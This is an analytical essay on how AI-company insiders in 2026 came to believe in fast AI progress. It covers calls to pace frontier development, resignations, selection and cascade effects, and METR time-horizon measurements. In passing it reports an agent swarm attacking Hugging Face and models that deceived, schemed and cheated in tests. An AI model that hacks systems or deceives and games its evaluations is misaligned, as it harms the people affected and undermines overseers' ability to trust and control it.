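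Amodei published several long essays in 2026, so readers can follow one insider's views through the year. In January he came close to roon's position. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a demanding version of AGI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he said its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" and called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" "fundamentally untenable".

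He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he said authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the technology is worth so much economically and militarily, and he said no one has a meaningful way to force them.

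He allowed one exception, which people quoting the word "inevitable" could easily leave out. If democracies denied China and other autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them, they could gain a lead of a few years and use some of it to build AI more carefully. He called this "a slight moderation". He was also more confident that powerful AI would arrive than about when, writing that it could be one or two years away or considerably further off.

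By September, Amodei was arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had also concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators.

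His position had changed only in part. He said pacing would not halt training, and the first two measures resemble the "slight moderation" of January. But in January he had thought an agreement among companies in democracies would achieve little because their rivals would keep going, and in September he asked for one. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

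His two reasons make a slowdown more worth attempting, but no easier to arrange. So when Amodei called slowing "untenable" in January, he may have meant partly that it would require giving up too much, and by September he was willing to give up more. The politics had also shifted. More than a thousand insiders had signed a public request, and by November he could point to a US–China hotline for AI incidents and a White House accord that advocated evaluators across the industry. His January statement was a forecast of what governments and companies would do, and it needed revising within eight months.

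In November, Amodei (2026) again set out his position on stopping, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps, including delaying its next big training run.

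He gave three reasons for that phrase: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These are reasons not to want a halt, but they don't show that a halt is impossible. His argument for that is the one he made in January about rival countries and enforcement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise applies only to Anthropic, which he has always thought could stop, and not to the wider race.

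### Pachocki, Hassabis and Altman

Pachocki's view leaves more room for a choice about AGI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported "a strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained" until AI systems drive their own development. He based this on internal results, which outsiders cannot inspect. Strictly, he was predicting that the current speed would last, and he expected the next jumps in capability to be at least as large as the recent ones. He described self-improving AI as where the current path leads, then added that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed".

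He is also helping to direct OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because, he wrote, he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, even though he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. The best argument he knows for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he doesn't think this justifies racing "at all costs".

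Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is publicly the most confident of these leaders about AGI and among the most open about what he doesn't know. In May 2026 he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to use the line, and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". The term usually means a point at which technological progress outpaces human understanding. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thought AGI could come in four years or sooner.

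In July Hassabis described AGI as a system with all the cognitive powers of the human brain and said it was "probably only a few short years away", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and said the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found serious risks. In the same proposal he said that nobody knows what will happen next, a line quoted in the headline of The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

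Altman's public statements have changed the most. In 2019 he said that technology happens because it is possible. In July 2026 he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to the White House about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios also reports that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so employees who supported it were not defying their employers.

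The bluntest public claim that nobody can stop came that September from someone outside the companies, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. "We can't pause," he said, because "the Chinese won't pause". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside insiders who were asking governments to do roughly what he said was impossible. A government that refuses to negotiate because it thinks the other side never would helps make a pause hard.

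### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September, the day Bessent spoke, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on AI training research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post got more than 115 million views in about a day.

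*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt they had to beat their rivals because none would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but that he was worried about what it would do later.

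Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for getting a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to do what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said that AI developers do believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

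Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from the frontier labs since 2023, and considered it different partly because current staff publicly agreed. Their agreement is decent evidence that the fear is sincere. Marks's remark about seniority is weaker evidence because he was reporting his impression of his colleagues. An anonymous poll inside the company could easily test that impression.

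Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's number is similar but more alarming, because it covers only ten years and the survey question had no deadline.

None of the three argued that AGI is unstoppable. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which explains why no single company stops. Coxon mentioned inevitability only as an excuse researchers might use, when he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to demand different conditions. All three presumably think those conditions can change. Coxon and Hubinger had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

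### Insiders who doubt the alarm

Public opposition from inside the companies is hard to find, and some of the clearest doubts come from people who signed the statement. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous but could become so within a couple of years. An anonymous Meta employee wrote that people had exaggerated the security skills of frontier models. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely.

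Others had reservations about slowing AI development. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan made in advance to one made in a panic. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. An OpenAI employee who posts as "viemccoy" was proud to have signed but promised to fight any permanent pause.

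Some insiders also reject the idea that disaster is certain, whatever they think of the pace of progress. In his January essay, Amodei criticises the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he says is a vague story about incentives presented as proof. A footnote gives the opposite view, which he understands to be that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: AI trained to follow instructions will not go rogue because nothing would give it such impulses. Amodei thinks the evidence is against LeCun, citing models that have deceived, schemed and cheated in tests.

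These comments probably understate the number of doubters, because someone who finds the alarm overblown has little reason to write an essay about it. xAI's staff were conspicuously missing from the signatories that Mowshowitz looked through, but this could have several explanations.

### Posts, essays, resignations and reports

Some insiders' public statements of these views are much more useful to a reader than others. Their usefulness depends mainly on how precisely the speaker states the claim, what the speaker stands to lose by making it, and whether anyone can check it later.

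| Form | Example from 2026 | Precision | Cost to the speaker | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Hubinger on extinction | Usually low; he gave a probability and a period | Low, unless it embarrasses an employer | Usually poor |
| Podcast or interview | Altman on pacing | Low | Low | Poor |
| Essay | Amodei, Pachocki | Fairly high, with reasons and hedges | Moderate, because critics can quote it for years | Mixed |
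| Collective statement | *Pacing the Frontier* | Low, because everyone must accept the wording | Low where the employer approves | Poor; it is mainly a request |
| Resignation letter | Coxon | Varies widely | High | Usually poor |
| Company report | OpenAI on AI-assisted research | High for whatever the company measures | Legal and commercial, borne mostly by the company | Good, if outsiders can see the data |

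The people who give up the most to speak out often don't make the most precise claims. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so he had no financial reason to talk up its value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) credited him with putting his money where his mouth was, but complained that he had left the most essential question unanswered. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier, was even less precise. In a resignation letter that Gizmodo examined, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises. He gave up a good job to say so, but the claim is too vague for any future event to show whether he was right.

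Giving up a lot to make a claim is evidence that someone believes it, but not that the claim is true. The computer scientist Cal Newport, replying to Coxon and Hubinger, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

A precise claim can also be impossible to check. Hubinger gave a number and a deadline, which roon did not. But if humanity is still alive in 2036, a 10% chance of extinction could still have been the right estimate, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to check. Amodei's September essay makes a claim that is easier to test. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027, security researchers should have some idea whether any AI system could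 do this. But Amodei said only that agents could have this ability by then, so he wouldn't clearly be wrong if none did.

Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." This kind of remark is the hardest to assess. He didn't say what would trigger a slowdown or when, so he could support one next month or never without contradicting himself.

Company reports are drier and more informative. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once (Fortune, 2026). That claim is specific, and OpenAI can publish the same figure next year, but the company chooses what to count and keeps the records. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that US law would require them to describe their risks to investors in a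 prospectus. Companies have more reason to be careful there than on X, because investors can sue over misleading statements.

A company can endorse pacing without changing what it does. Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker, complained that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

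### Pressure to speak and to keep quiet

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company supported the text. Junior employees there might have signed partly to fit in, which may partly explain the high share of Anthropic signatures. Even so, many of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, and they may have feared how strangers online, future employers or their own managers would react.

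Employees also hold shares that could soon be worth a great deal, and they know things their employers want to keep secret. Secrecy became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, by Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few other details.

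Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

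Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI dismissed the researchers without knowing what they shared. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and written in her comment that the world needs "a real slowdown option", but OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it too, so her signature is an unlikely cause. The researchers also wrote that they feared the way people inside and outside OpenAI were talking about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly what is prohibited may also avoid saying things that are allowed.

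## How insiders come to hold these views

Pressure at work can explain why someone signs a statement or keeps quiet, but not how people inside the companies came to believe that AI will soon do its own research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) examine that question most closely in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI would automate AI research and what would happen if it did. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

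The researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving what they already had. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and people who had left frontier companies were split. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one scientist at a frontier company expected much more gradual change than talk of an "intelligence explosion" suggests.

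Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25, about one in seven, agreed to be interviewed. Seven were found through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts at MATS, an AI safety training programme that also paid for the study. All three methods favour people who already find the subject interesting, although the interviewers asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but a sample chosen this way is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

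The counts are also approximate. Field read the transcripts and devised the categories alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have sorted the answers differently. For the charts, Claude classified each person's position from the transcript. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves, but according to its results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but neither is precise enough to rely on.

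The comparison is small, with seven people against nine. It is more believable because participants said their colleagues held similar views, and because researchers were already divided a year earlier, when Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Two expected AI to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, two expected only modest help, and four were in between. All eight thought engineering would be automated first, so they disagreed mainly about when.

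### Seeing the models early

The most obvious reason insiders might think differently is that they know more. In *How useful is the information you get* (May 2026), Buck, who writes for the safety group Redwood Research, estimated that joining a frontier company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar median. Buck talks to such staff all the time, so an ordinary reader is probably further behind insiders than he is.

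The lead has sometimes been much bigger than that. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for ten months. But employees see only some of their own company's secrets and none of other companies'. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was much better than most staff at American companies expected.

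Buck predicted that the gap would widen once AI began to speed up a leading company's research, and it may already have widened. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked the researchers. Insiders can also run models for longer. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that one Anthropic research run produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours, while a $200-a-month subscriber could get roughly 3 million in the same time.

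Seeing these models early makes insiders more accurate about what AI can do now and will do in the next few months. It helps them much less in judging whether AGI is five or thirty years away, and it doesn't settle what anyone should do. Mills's sources had access to much the same facts, yet some thought the problem of controlling the models was fixable and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

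Insiders also use the models every day and get a sense of how much faster this makes their work, but that sense is unreliable. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer, yet afterwards the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20%. People can also underestimate the gain. In an earlier trial, programmers finished a small self-contained task 56% faster with AI but guessed they had gained about 35%.

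The 2025 slowdown does not describe today's tools, and METR (2026) acknowledged in February that its attempt to update the result had problems with who took part. The original trial still matters because the programmers couldn't tell, even afterwards, whether AI had helped. In May METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times faster and their work 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Researchers at Anthropic estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this estimate as evidence of acceleration but considers it probably too high. Daily use therefore probably gives insiders a correct belief that AI helps them but an exaggerated sense of how much.

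### Remembering the objections that failed

One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and the sceptics' arguments at the time, which "just turned out to be false". It is reasonable to learn from that experience. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought that predicting the next word was very different from the kind of thinking that would produce mathematical ability. Two years later, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

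That researcher may have been partly right, though. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing tests, so something beyond predicting the next word did matter. But the researcher was wrong to imply that the missing piece would be hard to find. An insider who remembers only that the sceptic lost the argument will draw too strong a conclusion from it.

The memory makes insiders more accurate when they count their own side's disappointments as well. There have been some. Buck says OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning would not bring massive gains. It also matters whether a new objection resembles the old ones. Someone who has watched ten predictions of the form "AI will never do harder mathematics" fail has good grounds for ignoring the eleventh, but has learned almost nothing about whether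 anyone can build enough power stations. (Some of the interviewees named milestones of their own, such as AI completing 40-hour tasks, which later events can test.)

### Talking about it at work

All the participants from frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that the companies encouraged this. One said leaders brought up the risks on their own. Another said even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI had these conversations. But a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

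Talking with colleagues improves people's beliefs when they share new evidence or find flaws in each other's reasoning, but it can also just make them agree. The best data on this from inside a technology company are nearly twenty years old and come from Google, where employees bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) matched the bets of 1,463 people to the office seating plan. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a person was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side of a trade. People on different floors of one building agreed no more than people in different cities.

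Because American staff changed offices about every 90 days, Cowgill and colleagues could test whether neighbours influenced one another's bets or like-minded people simply sat together. People's bets resembled those of their current neighbours but hardly resembled those of the people they would sit beside three months later, so neighbours had evidently influenced one another. Most of the questions were marginal to people's jobs, and employees at AI companies may be more careful about AGI, which is central to theirs.

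A group's opinion can still have value despite this kind of influence. *Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) found that employees' bets at Google, Ford and a third company beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, cutting the average squared error by as much as a quarter. But those employees bet individually and won prizes for being right. Discussion at work lacks both conditions, so when it brings no new evidence, it mostly makes people more confident.

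### Who takes the job

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has suggested that the difference in views between companies and universities may simply reflect career choices. He told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company spending heavily on them. Participants in the interviews similarly described "deep believers" who leave academia for the labs.

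If researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to join frontier companies, this selection effect can make the belief much more common there than in the field, without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers believe present methods will soon lead to AGI. If 30% of the believers and 10% of the others take jobs at frontier companies, the companies hire 90 believers and 70 others. About 56% of the researchers at the companies then hold the belief, compared with 30% of the field.

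Recruitment makes agreement inside a company less informative than it looks, and a new recruit whose colleagues all agree may become more confident for no good reason. But recruitment doesn't make any one person's belief less accurate, and it may even bring together people who judged the technology well early on.

People also move between a small number of companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls this network "deeply insular" and gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, whose founding group had averaged three to four years at OpenAI. Dissenters sometimes leave the network altogether. Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that scaling up language models would produce human-level AI, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying a different approach. He was Meta's best-known doubter, so his departure presumably raised average belief in scaling there a little.

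The wider field isn't a neutral comparison either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can do. People who expected AI to fail would probably have chosen another field.

### Money and standing

Many of Anthropic's staff hold its shares, which now trade on the stock market. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to manage investors' expectations. Sceptical participants thought this encouraged exaggeration. An incentive to exaggerate doesn't necessarily change what people believe, but Google's bets suggest that working for a rising company can change their beliefs.

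In Google's internal prediction markets with two possible outcomes, the outcome that was better for the company traded at an average price of 46%, but it happened in only about 20% of those trades. New employees were especially optimistic. The bias grew by about four percentage points after a day when Google's shares did 2% better than usual. Prizes went to people who bet correctly, so the employees' optimism seems to have been sincere.

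The optimism appeared only in bets on outcomes that were largely up to Google's staff, such as whether they would finish a project or open an office. Bets on demand for Google's products showed no such bias. Whether a company will automate its own research is much more like the first kind of question, so it makes sense to be extra suspicious of insiders' timetables. Google's employees also became less biased with experience, because every bet was settled by the end of the quarter, but someone forecasting AGI may wait many years for a result.

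There is less evidence about the role of status. At a company whose purpose is to build AGI, believing that AGI is near makes a person's work seem important, and expressing doubt could make meetings awkward. People can also absorb the belief without thinking it through. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian parliamentarians that he had asked engineers at an AI company what they would do once they succeeded and had no jobs. Some said they would click "accept suggestion" all day, and others said they would take a holiday.

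Money and status probably bias insiders towards early dates for AGI, but it is harder to see how either would make them frightened. Many of the people Mills spoke to thought their employers' best models were too dangerous to sell, an opinion that could cost a shareholder a lot of money.

### Why academics doubt it

Academics form their views in similar ways, and their reasons deserve the same scrutiny. Participants described universities as sceptical places, shaped by decades in which AI researchers announced breakthroughs that never came. This history gives academics a realistic idea of how often excitement ends in disappointment, which makes them more accurate when the latest excitement resembles the earlier ones but misleads them if something has changed. A researcher who learned to ignore grand claims in the 1990s would have been right for years and then missed most of what AI has done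 since.

Criticism is also rewarded more in a university. One professor described the attitude as "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Peer review catches mistakes in particular papers, so this habit makes academics more accurate about specific results. It helps less with forecasts, because a reviewer can reject an overstated claim without saying what will happen instead, and nobody tracks the advances that reviewers wrongly thought impossible. The habit may therefore increase academics' confidence about where AI is heading more than it improves their accuracy.

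One PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at a frontier company thought academics also worried about losing funding. Both fears silence people who may have good evidence, which makes academic opinion less accurate and makes it look more unanimous than it is. The same happens at a company where doubters keep quiet.

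Academics see new models later and have less computing power to test them with, so they are less accurate about what AI can currently do. One scientist at a frontier company thought academics were "less clued in" than many politicians. But this can't explain the whole disagreement. A PhD student who argued that the language models of 2025 couldn't produce groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

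A professor in China reported that AI companies there focused on useful products and making money, and that people thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years off. Staff at those companies also see their own models early and profit if they succeed. If the professor was right, early access and money aren't enough to make people believe an intelligence explosion is near, and local culture and recruitment must explain much of that belief. But this was one person's impression in 2025, and Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative.

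### When agreement stops being evidence

Thousands of people at frontier companies may share a belief because each has good evidence for it, or because most of them are relying on a few who spoke first. Economists call an extreme version of this reliance an information cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*).

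Suppose employees take turns predicting whether AI will automate AI research by 2028, and that yes and no start out equally likely. Each has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. Evidence for yes turns up 60% of the time if the true answer is yes and 40% of the time if it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by 60/40, or 1.5. Evidence for no divides them by 1.5.

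Ann and Bob each have evidence that points to yes, and both say yes. Carol's evidence points to no, but she can work out what Ann and Bob must have seen. Her odds are therefore 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5 to 1 in favour of yes, so she says yes against her own evidence. Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have said yes whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after him, so a thousand more people could agree without adding any evidence.

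(The sum assumes that Bob would have said no if his evidence had pointed that way. In fact it would have exactly balanced Ann's answer. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person in that position tosses a coin, which makes Bob's yes less informative. It multiplies the odds by only about 1.14, but Carol still ends up with 1.14 to 1 in favour of yes, and the cascade begins anyway.)

With the simpler assumption, the group settles on the wrong answer about 31% of the time, however large it is. If 101 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Cascades are also fragile, because the odds that the group is right never rise above 2.25 to 1. Evidence that is right 80% of the time would divide those odds by four if it contradicted the group, so one person with such evidence can overturn the agreement of everyone before.

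A pure cascade seems unlikely within one AI company, because colleagues show each other experiments and can try the models themselves. It is more plausible between companies. A rival's staff can see that OpenAI is hiring, buying chips and talking about automated research, but they can't see the results that persuaded it. If they take those actions as evidence and speed up, OpenAI may take that as confirmation of its own view.

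Imitation can also help people form more accurate views. *Learning Through Imitation (2026)* reports an experiment in which everyone could see all the evidence, so watching what others chose gave them no new facts. Participants still did better when they could see others' choices, presumably because some people interpret evidence better than others. A young engineer who copies a colleague with good judgement may end up closer to the truth.

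A company could test fairly easily whether its staff are in a cascade by asking new employees for a private forecast on their first day, before they hear their colleagues' views, and again six months later, with reasons. If the forecasts moved towards the company's average and people's reasons were mostly that colleagues seemed sure, that would suggest a cascade. If people instead cited experiments they had seen, that would suggest learning. Forecasts should also fall after a disappointing training run if staff are learning, because people in a cascade ignore private bad news. *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)* proposes regular staff surveys on how much AI speeds up research, with comparisons between teams, and those surveys could include these questions.

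No company seems to have published such data. The disagreement Mills found inside Anthropic and OpenAI counts against a complete cascade, at least on whether the companies can control their models, though the network's insularity makes one more likely. Until better evidence appears, the safest assumption is that 500 employees who have seen and discussed the same internal results provide far fewer than 500 independent opinions.

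### Are the warnings marketing?

Some academics think the companies' talk is marketing. Kristian Kersting, a leading AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that have to pay off. He paraphrased their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor say more broadly that insiders have an incentive to say what suits them commercially and "a track record of doing so".

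The charge is strongest against predictions that AGI is near. Such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into data centres, and do the speaker little harm if AGI arrives later than predicted. The charge is weaker against warnings that AGI is dangerous. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when he had a very valuable company to run, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If he were using fear to promote the company, one might expect his warnings to have grown stronger.

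The heads of other companies that profit from AI have mostly avoided the subject or dismissed it. Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, and Nvidia still sold enormous numbers of chips. Warnings also invite regulation, as when the New York lawmakers called for a pacing framework.

The theory that the public warnings are an act fits the warnings from staff least well. Mills's anonymous sources said their companies' best products might be impossible to release safely, and several accused executives of being out of touch with the danger. The frontier researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were also anonymous, so they gained no publicity by taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Duvenaud testified that lab employees discuss these things openly on Twitter, and that theirs is "not a secret insider opinion". If the warnings were an act, one would expect staff to talk differently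 in private.

Warnings can still benefit the companies that issue them, however. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, and investors may conclude that a slightly weaker version will be worth a lot. Talk of danger can attract researchers who want to make AI safe, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than the companies that asked for them. As Bores complained, a company that calls for rules can also lobby against them. Parekh suggests that insiders' public worries may be the next best way to slow the industry down if governments won't.

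Self-interest can also favor certain views without anyone lying. Investors prefer founders who believe they are about to change the world, the founders hire people who agree, and the company gives the most prominent platform to those whose sincere opinions help it most. An employee who speaks anonymously and against the company's interests has escaped most of that filtering, but may still have picked up the belief from coworkers.

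## Whether AI progress is accelerating

Insiders can pick up beliefs from one another, but outsiders can now check the claim that AI progress is accelerating against some measurements. The claim is probably true for tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. Nobody knows precisely how big the speed-up is, or how much of it comes from AI doing AI research.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

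In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR finds its time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

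Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, but someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks of about an hour.

People often misread the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do half a day of anyone's job, because the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than a professional who knows it well. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three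 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, it was as long as 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

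The long-run doubling time up to 2025 was about seven months. Had that continued, one hour would have become 2^(20/7), or about seven hours, after 20 months. Growing from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which works out at 4.2 months each. (METR's figure of 3.6 months comes from a trend through many models, so it need not match a calculation from two points.)

This calculation has a weakness, because METR used different tasks at the start and end of the period. By January 2026 its old set had few tasks that the best models couldn't do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. If METR overestimated how long people need for the new tasks by a factor of two, relative to the old ones, the comparable figure would be 13.5 hours and the doubling time 5.3 months. The overestimate would have to be nearly fourfold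 to bring the doubling time back to seven months. So the change of tasks makes the size of the speed-up uncertain, but probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up.

Much of the speed-up came before 2026, however. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) already estimated that the doubling time had fallen well below its historical level. In January, METR (2026) estimated a shorter doubling time from a newer set of tasks than from an older one.

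| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Long-run trend | About 210 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 so far | About 135 days |
| METR, January 2026, older tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
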